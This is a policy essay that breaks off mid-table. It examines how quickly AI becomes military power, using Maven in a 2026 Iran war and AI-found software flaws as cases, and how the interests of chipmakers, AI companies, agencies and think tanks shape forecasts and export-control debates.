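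Some of the people they interviewed were closer to the sceptics. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, said that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it, and compared an army that cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast who cannot open his mouth. Another expert said that officials have enough information about AI but do not yet really believe it. If so, a government with the best models could still be slow to turn them into military power, and a rival with weaker models but more determined officials might overtake it.

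### Maven in the Iran war

The public knows more about targeting than about any other military use of AI. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. According to Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, this was the first time the US military had acknowledged such use of AI in individual strikes. The software company Palantir developed the project into the Maven Smart System, and Anthropic's Claude was added to it in late 2024 (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

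The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It can also suggest which unit should strike a target and with which weapon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders had previously needed eight or nine separate systems.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The White House said American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets after 38 days.

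Optimists and sceptics can both cite this history. Maven took almost nine years to go from its first project to use in a war on this scale. But the armed forces took little more than a year to go from adding a large language model to using it in a major campaign. They could move this fast partly because they already had the aircraft, missiles and trained crews, so they largely skipped the production step.

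The war also showed that a military can hit most of its targets without winning. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tanker crews dared to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

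Optimists can fairly reply that Maven performed the tasks its users gave it and was never meant to choose the war's aims. Another weakness in the sceptics' use of the case is that the United States would have had overwhelming air power anyway, so the total number of targets does not show how much Maven added. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many targets the same staff could have prepared without it, and how many of the extra strikes had any military value.

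Iran was also a much weaker opponent than China would be. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because soldiers camouflage them. The newspaper also cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are too old to describe the system that Central Command used in Iran, but a capable enemy would still try to hide from it.

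#### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182, according to KEYT. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, although Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

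The school in Minab stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. By the time of the strike, the school had its own walls and entrances and a playground. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database.

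Accounts differ over AI's role in the Minab school strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that sources familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The sources said that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, and that the Minab compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades. In September, officials described an unreleased Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account as a cascade of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Pentagon says that Maven does not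 select targets independently and that human commanders decide.

These accounts can be reconciled fairly easily. People failed to correct a record, the software passed the error on, and a faster process left other people less time to catch it. If that is roughly what happened, the main weakness was in turning the model's capability into a working system. A better model would not have helped much if it had used the same database and nobody had asked it to check the entry.

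Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir responded with dozens of changes to the system within seven months, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the military's official databases. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts also hope automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps will catch similar mistakes. An optimist would stress that a military at war rewrote its software in months, while a sceptic would stress that it did so only after a disaster whose causes, an official told KEYT, went back years.

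### Cyber operations

Hacking skips most of the slow steps because it needs no new factories and many of its targets are already online. If both sides need only weeks to put a new ability to use, a and b in the formula nearly cancel out, and a six-month lead in AI becomes roughly a six-month lead in cyber operations.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated in October that models anyone can download trail the best models in cybersecurity by about six or seven months. The Cipher Brief article puts China's lag in AI generally at two or three months, so overall rankings may understate how long a militarily useful lead lasts. Half a year is still short for an advantage that is supposed to last, though a state with access to a laboratory's unreleased models could have a longer lead.

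Mythos had already removed most of the doubt about the capability. In October, researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP's developers issued fixes on 21 October. Five days later, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks.

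In the PHP case, turning AI into military power took days, and so did the defence. But the researchers who found the flaws wanted to repair them. A state that found them first could have kept them secret for use in a war, and the public might never have learned how much damage they could do.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption does not hold attackers back. It can even help them, because defenders have to persuade thousands of organisations to install security updates. Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that even if mathematicians had quickly produced encryption that quantum computers could not break, organisations would have needed many years to switch to it. An armed force with excellent AI could therefore remain exposed because a contractor or power company was late to update its systems.

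Weisiger accepts that cyber operations are where AI is most likely to far outperform people, but doubts that they could leave an enemy defenceless. States keep their most critical systems disconnected from other networks, and he thinks AGI would have no reliable way to get past this separation. Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, yet it has not disabled the country. Fearon writes that if one side could repair all its own weaknesses while shutting down the enemy's command systems, its conventional forces would benefit greatly, at least for a while, but he does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides could hack each other equally well, he thinks the result might be slightly more peaceful, since neither could trust its own complicated plans to work.

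Russia's experience is good evidence about hacking by people, but weaker evidence about AI models that find thousands of software flaws. The discoveries of 2026 have settled most of the argument about whether AI can find such flaws, but not the argument about whether this leads to military power, because finding a flaw in a browser does not show that a cyberattack could stop an army.

### Whether one threshold is enough

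The two cases partly support the idea that AI becomes military power quickly in software and slowly in hardware, but Maven is software and it took years. It may be more useful to ask whether a new ability can work with what an armed force already has. The delays below are rough judgements, and the last one relies more on Fearon's argument than on experience.

| Use of AI | What it needs besides the model | Likely delay | Useful indicator |
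|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A small team and targets with unrepaired flaws | Weeks to months | How many serious flaws AI finds, and how quickly defenders repair them |
| Targeting with existing weapons | Accurate records and trained staff | About a year or more | How many targets staff can check properly in a day |
| New weapons and sensors | Factories, testing and new doctrine | Several years | Working prototypes and monthly production |

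A single threshold for "AI" combines all three. An official might reasonably conclude that AI passed a dangerous level for hacking in April 2026 but is still far from one for submarine detection. Separate thresholds would make that position easier to state and criticise.

They would not make chip controls any more selective, because the same chips can serve all three purposes. Suppose a ban on chip sales costs the seller 2 whatever happens. There is a 50% chance of serious hacking by the rival, with a loss of 3, but the ban would prevent only a tenth of that loss, because the rival already has models and chips that are good enough. There is also a 10% chance that AI gives the rival decisive new weapons, with a loss of 40, and the ban would prevent half of it. The expected benefit of the ban is

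0.5 × 3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 40 × 0.5 = 0.15 + 2 = 2.15,

which is slightly more than it costs. Now suppose that serious hacking becomes certain. The benefit rises only to 2.30. If the chance of decisive weapons falls from 10% to 9%, the benefit drops to 1.95 and the ban is no longer worthwhile. With these figures, one percentage point of doubt about weapons matters more than complete certainty about hacking.

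Different figures would change the result, and a ban that stopped most hacking would be easier to justify on that ground alone. Still, the example is a reason for caution about treating Mythos as proof that chip controls are necessary, as Feith nearly does. Mythos is a much better argument for controls on the models themselves, since officials can test how well a model hacks before they let a company sell it abroad.

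### Evidence that would change minds about conversion

Sceptics should change their minds if a state used AI to shut down a well-prepared rival's command systems for days or weeks, including those disconnected from other networks. If a new weapon designed by an AI reached mass use within a year, that would count heavily against Fearon's account of the middle steps. Weisiger's argument would be seriously weakened if armies with better AI repeatedly broke through the prepared defences of otherwise equal opponents.

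Optimists should become less confident if AI keeps finding serious flaws through 2027 and defenders keep repairing them before anyone does lasting damage, or if armies with the best models repeatedly lose their advantage to jamming and camouflage. The Iran war is already some evidence for their opponents' view, since a large advantage in AI and almost everything else did not bring a conclusive victory. Optimists can answer that Maven is not superintelligence, but this postpones the test until superintelligence exists. Brundage's forecast is easier to check. If AI does nearly all computer work better and more cheaply than people at the end of 2027, and by 2029 no armed force has gained an important new ability outside hacking, his warning about weeks or months will look mistaken.

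Governments could start measuring how readily AI becomes military power now. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking how long a country would take, after a political decision, to put its computing power to national use. A broader measure would include the time from a model's release to its first large-scale military use, and then the time until an enemy found an effective response. Armed forces keep most of this information secret, and outsiders often cannot tell military AI from civilian AI. But the Pentagon could publish its findings on Minab, including how long staff had to check each target and whether Maven had shortened that time.

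## How commercial and bureaucratic interests shape the estimates

Most people who estimate how fast AI will improve, or how quickly it will become military power, have a stake in the answer. Chip companies earn more if officials think exports are safe, and armed forces get more money if officials think a rival is ahead. Each side in the export debate uses these interests to explain why the other is wrong. That explanation is often too simple, because an interest can affect an estimate in several ways, some of which involve no dishonesty or even bias.

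### Four ways an interest can affect an estimate

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence, often without noticing, so that it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. The psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the research on it in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). In one of her experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men found it about equally convincing however much they consumed. The difference among women disappeared when the article described the danger as mild.

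Kunda concluded that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that a neutral observer might accept. Motivated reasoning should therefore do the most harm where evidence is thin. A chip executive, for example, could easily believe that last quarter's sales will make no difference to a war in 2032, because there is little evidence to show otherwise.

Deliberate advocates present the arguments that help their employers and leave out the rest, whatever they privately think.

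Selection can skew the range of opinion within an institute even if nobody changes an estimate to please an employer. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 analysts expect AI to become decisive soon. An institute that studies AI catastrophes advertises for staff, and 30 of those 200 apply, along with 8 of the other 800. If the institute hires all 38, then 79% of its staff expect decisive AI, compared with 20% of the profession. A journalist who calls the institute will therefore get a very unrepresentative opinion.

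An official's job makes some consequences easier to see than others. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, argues that government decisions often come out of bargaining between officials who each see a different part of the problem. A trade official hears from companies that have lost sales, while an intelligence officer reads about where smuggled chips went. Both may describe what they see accurately. But officials' jobs do not fully determine their views. On the first day of the crisis, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that Soviet missiles in Cuba did not change the strategic balance at all, while the military chiefs in his own department thought they changed it substantially.

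An outside observer would see the same thing under all four mechanisms, an employee whose opinion suits the employer, but the mechanisms differ in what would happen if that employee changed jobs.

| Mechanism | Does he believe his estimate? | Likely result of moving from a chip company to an intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Yes | His estimate drifts over months or years |
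| Deliberate advocacy | Not necessarily | His public statements change at once |
| Selection | Yes | His estimate stays the same |
| Office-holding | Yes | He accepts the same facts but stresses different costs |

Office-holding mainly affects two terms in the decision rule: K, the loss from wrongly withholding AI, and L, the loss from wrongly spreading it. Better evidence about AI would do little to resolve the disagreement between the trade official and the intelligence officer, because they differ over whose losses count. Motivated reasoning can distort any term, but it probably distorts p, the probability of a decisive advantage, the most because p is the hardest to check.

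### Chip sellers

Nvidia has the largest commercial interest in selling AI chips abroad, and the toolmaker ASML is in a similar position. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued before the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Under questioning, he said American companies should be free to sell older generations of chips in China if the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt called this "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

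The money at stake is, for now, smaller than the argument about it suggests. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips to China in the third quarter before it stopped the shipments. That was about 2% of its reported total revenue of $115.8 billion. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company has left Chinese data centres out of its next revenue forecast.

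Nvidia's interest in the Chinese market has continued since its shipments there ended. In May 2025 Huang estimated the potential market at about $50 billion a year, which would be roughly 11% of Nvidia's revenue at its current rate. Nvidia also has reason to worry that Huawei could use a protected home market to grow and then compete with it elsewhere.

CBS News reported in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a campaign costing nearly $10.5 million to protect the industry's sales to China, and helped direct lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association. The total is uncertain. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, Pritchard (2026) found that Nvidia's own team had reported spending $4.97 million on lobbying in 2025, and could not trace $3.7 million of the CBS figure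 in the filings.

Even the lower lobbying figure, $4.97 million, could be a good investment. At Nvidia's average gross margin of about 75%, a quarter with $2.4 billion of sales would produce $1.8 billion in gross profit. If Nvidia paid the government's 25% fee on all of those sales, about $1.2 billion would remain. The lobbying would pay for itself if it raised the chance of one such quarter by about 0.4 percentage points. A company would have reason to spend this much whether or not its executives believed their own arguments, so the spending shows that Nvidia cares about the outcome but is very little evidence of whether Huang is sincere.

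#### What the senators thought of Huang's motives

The senators who questioned Huang agreed that his judgement had been bad but explained it differently. Elizabeth Warren said he had "repeatedly lied" to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She also said he had successfully lobbied to remove chip restrictions from the previous year's defence bill (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*).

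Ruben Gallego's explanation was closer to motivated reasoning. He thought Huang had wanted to keep the share price high, and that "maybe you didn't actually do it on purpose", according to Decoding Fox News. He said he did not attribute the sales to sympathy for Chinese communism or to Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. Britt thought the problem was arrogance.

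Huang's own account seems closest to the explanation that his job shaped his judgment. He wrote that he had spent over thirty years on technology and growth, and until recently "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. This is plausible, since a chief executive spends his days with customers and engineers, but he would also have reason to say it if the alternative were to admit lying.

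Nothing said at the hearing could settle which account is right. Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. But a company that obeys every export rule can still underestimate the danger of its sales.

### AI companies

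Companies that train models can benefit from limits on chip exports. Anthropic has campaigned for tight controls on chip sales to China since at least early 2025. These controls hold back the Chinese laboratories that compete with it and may leave more chips for American buyers.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules of their industry to benefit themselves. Sacks was mainly complaining about state laws on AI safety, which rich companies can afford to obey more easily than start-ups can. The charge applies at least as well to export controls.

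A company that sincerely feared advanced AI in Chinese hands would ask for the same controls as one seeking a commercial advantage. Telling these motives apart requires looking at what Anthropic does when its stated beliefs cost it money, and its record is mixed.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they were based. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. But Anthropic also stood to benefit, because the decision made it harder for Chinese competitors to copy its models through distillation.

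Two months later, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which created a better test of whether Anthropic's position merely followed its interests. The following January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A company that merely followed its interests would probably have been less critical of sales that a large investor and essential supplier wanted to make.

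In July 2025 *Wired* published an internal memo in which Amodei said Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He had earlier worried about giving authoritarian governments influence over AI, and he conceded in the memo that the investment would enrich "dictators". He argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without the money. He compromised a principle when keeping it would have meant giving up funding, although he was unusually open about doing so.

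Sacks has interests too, as a professional investor in technology companies, many of which would prefer less regulation. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay critical of both camps, describes him as the leader of a Big Tech faction that sees export controls mostly as lost earnings. Dismissing Anthropic's argument because of its interests would mean dismissing his as well.

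Neither side of the export debate has an advantage in lobbying spending. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Anthropic's spending had more than doubled in a year. Nvidia was also expanding its presence in Washington and formed a political action committee in August, according to *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying* (Lee, 2026).

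POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's figures add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may also have counted payments to outside lobbying firms. The totals cover every subject the companies lobby on, and Anthropic and OpenAI also listed cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, so the totals don't show how much the companies spent on export controls.

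POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, as saying that all the money is on the side of "no regulation". This is at least partly wrong, since the same article notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

### Security agencies

The history of American estimates of Soviet weapons is a reason not to treat security agencies as neutral judges, though people who distrust companies sometimes do. That history does not show that agencies always exaggerate.

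#### The bomber and missile gaps

At a Moscow air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force flew its new heavy bombers past foreign observers, then apparently sent some of the same aircraft round again to make the fleet look larger. American intelligence estimates soon projected that the Soviet Union would have about 500 to 800 heavy bombers by around 1960, but it ended up with fewer than 200. After these estimates, Congress added roughly $900 million to the US Air Force's budget.

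The same thing happened with the missile gap. In June 1961, a national intelligence estimate put the number of operational Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at between 50 and 100, while Air Force intelligence thought there were at least 120. By September, with better satellite photographs, the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25, compared with a true figure of about four.

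The Air Force flew America's bombers and controlled most of its long-range missiles, so it had the most to gain from high estimates. Army and Navy intelligence tended to favour lower ones, and their services competed with the Air Force for money. All three agencies read the same secret reports, and their disagreements matched their budget interests, so it is reasonable to suspect that those interests influenced their estimates.

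That explanation is incomplete. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile before the United States did, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that its factories were turning missiles out like sausages. Before the satellites, analysts could not see most of the country, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make and assumed that they would make them. An honest analyst could have made that mistake. Politicians also used the gap for their own purposes. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, which was closer to advocacy than to analysis.

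#### The first Soviet atomic bomb

On 20 September 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and more probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August, and President Truman announced the test three days after the report.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had made a much larger error. He thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he had worked to buy up the world's supply of high-grade uranium ore and believed the Soviets had very little. He had therefore staked part of his reputation on denying them uranium, and he overestimated how well this would work. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the project's scientific leaders, had correctly warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four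 years. Their estimate suited them too, because they wanted international control of the bomb.

Groves's mistake may be the closest parallel to the present debate. An official who has spent years building chip controls has a reason to overestimate e, the share of the loss that withholding prevents. The official may also have a reason to exaggerate the rival's progress to win funding for enforcement. These incentives push in opposite directions, and a critic who knows only the official's job cannot tell which will be stronger.

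American estimates erred in the other direction again in the 1960s. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared a decade of Pentagon forecasts with what the Soviet Union later built, and found that those for long-range missiles had mostly been too low. Perhaps officials had overcorrected after the missile gap. The bomber and missile gaps became famous because they were embarrassing exaggerations, so anyone who remembers only those two cases will expect security agencies to exaggerate more than they do.

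#### Agencies with interests on both sides

The Commerce Department has to promote American exports as well as restrict dangerous ones, so its leaders are likely to notice both lost sales and security risks, though not necessarily equally. The government has also had its own money at stake since the chip sales to China began. A 25% fee on $2.4 billion of chips would bring in $600 million in a single quarter.

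Warren, a political opponent of President Trump, went further at the hearing. She alleged that Commerce had reportedly silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed, and that Trump and the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently owned Nvidia shares. The White House told Mollman and Feldman that its position had been consistent and that America's most advanced chips must go to American companies. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

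### Think tanks, forecasters and evaluators

Institutes that study AI usually rely on donors rather than chip sales for their funding. The foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy, which takes the dangers of advanced AI very seriously, gave $55 million to set up CSET, the Georgetown research centre. It has also made large grants to RAND and the Forecasting Research Institute. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. On the other side, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which has warned about the cost of export controls to American chipmakers, receives funding from technology companies.

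Researchers with the same funder can reach different conclusions about AI progress. Tom Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy when he published his 2023 model, which gave a median takeoff of about three years. The same foundation supported the Forecasting Research Institute, whose experts expect AI to outperform most professionals only around 2050. A donor probably has more influence over which questions researchers study than over their conclusions. An institute with a grant to study catastrophic risk will publish more about catastrophes than about lost exports, even if every paper is careful. An official who reads whatever arrives could then have a detailed estimate of L and a very rough one of K.

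Individual authors have stakes too. Leopold Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm around the time he published his memo, and it makes money if AI progresses quickly. This gives him a reason to want others to share his view, but it also means he loses money if he is wrong. Two of the three people who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, have run companies that sell military technology. Sceptics are less likely to have a financial stake in the outcome, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have built public reputations on the claim that people exaggerate what AI can do, and abandoning it would be embarrassing.

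#### Who evaluates the models

RAND's report on forecasting recommends that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that governments and foundations pay for continuous testing of AI outside the leading laboratories. Sarma and colleagues compare this with the outside scrutiny that climate models and economic projections already receive.

Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced an excellent score on it. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. OpenAI said it had not trained on the problems, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. The score may have been fair, but outsiders had no good way to check.

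Evaluators also struggle to be independent of AI companies because they need access to unreleased models, which only the companies can give. METR said in 2025 that it did not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company could still stop cooperating with an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

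RAND also has a stake in its recommendation, because it calls for more money for organisations already doing some outside testing and lists itself among them. Philanthropic gifts partly fund the centre that produced the report, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the main drafting under human direction. None of this makes the recommendation wrong, and it would be odd to reject outside testing because the people who know how to do it have a financial interest in it.

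### Testing the accusation of bias

A speaker's interest in the outcome makes a statement less informative, but doesn't make it false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a chip sale is harmless, and that the seller would call it harmless 95% of the time if it were and 90% of the time if it were not. After hearing the seller call it harmless, the official should raise the estimate to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. The statement is very weak evidence, but it gives no reason to lower the estimate, so it is a mistake to conclude that a sale must be dangerous because a lobbyist defends it.

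The parties with a stake in the estimates are often also the best informed. Nvidia knows at least the first buyers of its chips, and Anthropic knows what its unreleased models can do. An official who ignored both companies would have fewer conflicts of interest to consider, but much less information. Three kinds of evidence can help officials decide how far to trust interested parties.

#### Statements against interest

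A chip company would seldom say that criminals were smuggling its products into China unless it were true. Suppose it would say this 30% of the time if smuggling were happening and 1% of the time if it were not. An official who thought smuggling was 50% likely should then raise that estimate to about 97% after hearing the company say it.

In May 2025 Nvidia mocked a claim by Anthropic that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, and Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. At the Senate hearing he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This is the clearest example so far in the debate of someone speaking against their own interest. But Huang was under oath, and after extensive press reports a denial would have been riskier than an admission. Officials already knew that smuggling was real, and his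 admission gives them little basis for judging whether to trust Nvidia's next estimate.

Some smaller examples are more useful because the people involved acted voluntarily. Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, said in 2025 that the most advanced chips "should be export controlled", according to an essay in Phenomenal World, which treats the remark as a formality before her real point about sales. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group now forecasts a rapid takeoff, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, expecting to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is very good evidence that he means what he says, but not that his dates are right.

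#### Views that change when the interest changes

In March 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its AI strategy, and no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World. By September, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had personally persuaded the president to allow sales of a weaker chip to China, executives were repeating the case for exports.

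The companies probably wanted the export sales all along and spoke up when the president seemed willing to listen. Neither the evidence about AI nor their financial interest had changed much in six months, but their chance of success had. This pattern fits advocacy better than motivated reasoning. Nvidia had also criticised the Biden administration's export rules in January 2025, so its opposition to controls was not new.

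If Beijing keeps American chips out for several years, Nvidia will have much less to gain from arguing for sales to China. If Huang still argues then that exports are good for American security, that will be some evidence that he believes it and isn't just promoting sales. He was still defending sales of older chips two weeks after Nvidia reported that its shipments had stopped, but that is far too soon to tell, and he may expect the market to reopen. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says only that the halt has raised doubts about the future of the licensing agreement.

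Amodei's decisions are a similar test, with mixed results. He kept his view of chip sales after Nvidia's investment, but the need for capital overcame his reluctance to take Gulf money. Researchers could test this more systematically by comparing what officials and analysts wrote before and after moving between government, industry and think tanks. A sudden change in the first month after a move would suggest that they were advocating for their new employer, while no change would suggest that the employer had chosen someone who already shared its views.

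Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Their employer's interests cannot explain that difference. The finding is probably the best evidence that much of the disagreement is honest, though it does not rule out a bias that everyone in the organisation shares.

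#### Scored forecasts

Anyone can accuse a forecaster of bias before the results are in. Once they are, a biased forecaster's errors should repeatedly favor his interests, as Air Force intelligence's did when it overestimated Soviet bomber and missile forces.

Benjamin Todd's comparison of forecasts of AI progress is the closest thing to a test of whether commercial interests bias them. AI company leaders slightly overestimated progress, which fits the accusation that they exaggerate because they profit from excitement about AI. But superforecasters, who had no obvious stake, underestimated progress by more, so an official who ignored the leaders because of their interests would have done worse than one who believed them. The comparison covers only 18 months, however, and a forecaster who always expects rapid progress will do well whenever progress is rapid.

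The estimates that matter most for export policy have had much less testing. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few forecasts whose outcomes are known, and the shortage is even worse for forecasts about the effects of controls. Huang told investors in May 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". Supporters of controls reply that Huawei will remain far behind. Neither side gave a date and a figure for, say, Huawei's sales outside China. Until they do, each side can keep attributing the other's position to its interests without finding out who was right.

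## Why the United States, the Netherlands and Japan differ over chipmaking tools

The United States can restrict sales of Nvidia's chips on its own, but China buys many of its chipmaking tools from the Netherlands and Japan. All three governments restrict sales of these tools to China, citing national security, but they disagree about how far the restrictions should go. As of December 2026, Congress is preparing to vote on the MATCH Act, which would impose American controls on Dutch and Japanese companies if their governments did not adopt matching ones.

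### What the machines do and who makes them

Immersion DUV machines print circuits by shining light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a thin layer of water onto a silicon wafer. They can print lines about 38 nanometres wide in a single exposure. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print lines about 13 nanometres wide. A factory without EUV can make finer circuits by exposing the same layer several times and shifting the pattern slightly each time. This takes longer and spoils more chips, but the Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes its advanced chips this way.

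ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and outside China only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sell immersion DUV machines. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, dominates the market for equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive chemicals. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are strongest in machines that add, remove and inspect layers of material. An advanced chip takes hundreds of steps to make, so a factory that lacks one essential tool can't make full use of the others. But if two countries make similar tools and only one bans their export, most buyers will switch to the other country's suppliers.

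### How the controls grew

The Dutch government licensed ASML to export an EUV machine to China in 2018. The first Trump administration lobbied against the sale, and the government did not renew the licence when it expired in 2019. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The government stopped these sales without a ban, because EUV machines already needed an export licence and it has not issued one for a Chinese customer since.

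On 18 December 2020 the Dutch cabinet confidentially adopted a framework for deciding on semiconductor exports. On the same day, perhaps by coincidence, the United States put SMIC on its list of restricted companies. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, described the framework to parliament in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022). The framework aims to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid undesirable strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

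Schreinemacher wrote that letter less than two months after the American rules of 7 October 2022. Those rules stopped American companies from supplying tools to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and American citizens and residents from helping them. The rules affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff. The Dutch government's stated priorities at the time were to find out what Dutch companies could still do and to discuss with Washington the unintended effects on competition.

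In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding that their governments have never published. On 8 March Schreinemacher told parliament in a second *Brief van de Minister* (2023) that the Netherlands would require licences for the most advanced immersion DUV machines and for some deposition tools, which add thin layers of material to a wafer. The Dutch would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so Schreinemacher thought agreement unlikely. The government therefore made a national list, which European Union law allows for reasons of public security.

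Japan's trade ministry, METI, announced its own list on 31 March 2023. The list required export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching. Exporters could use a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and regions, not including China. METI said that the list was not aimed at any particular country.

| In force | Government | Control |
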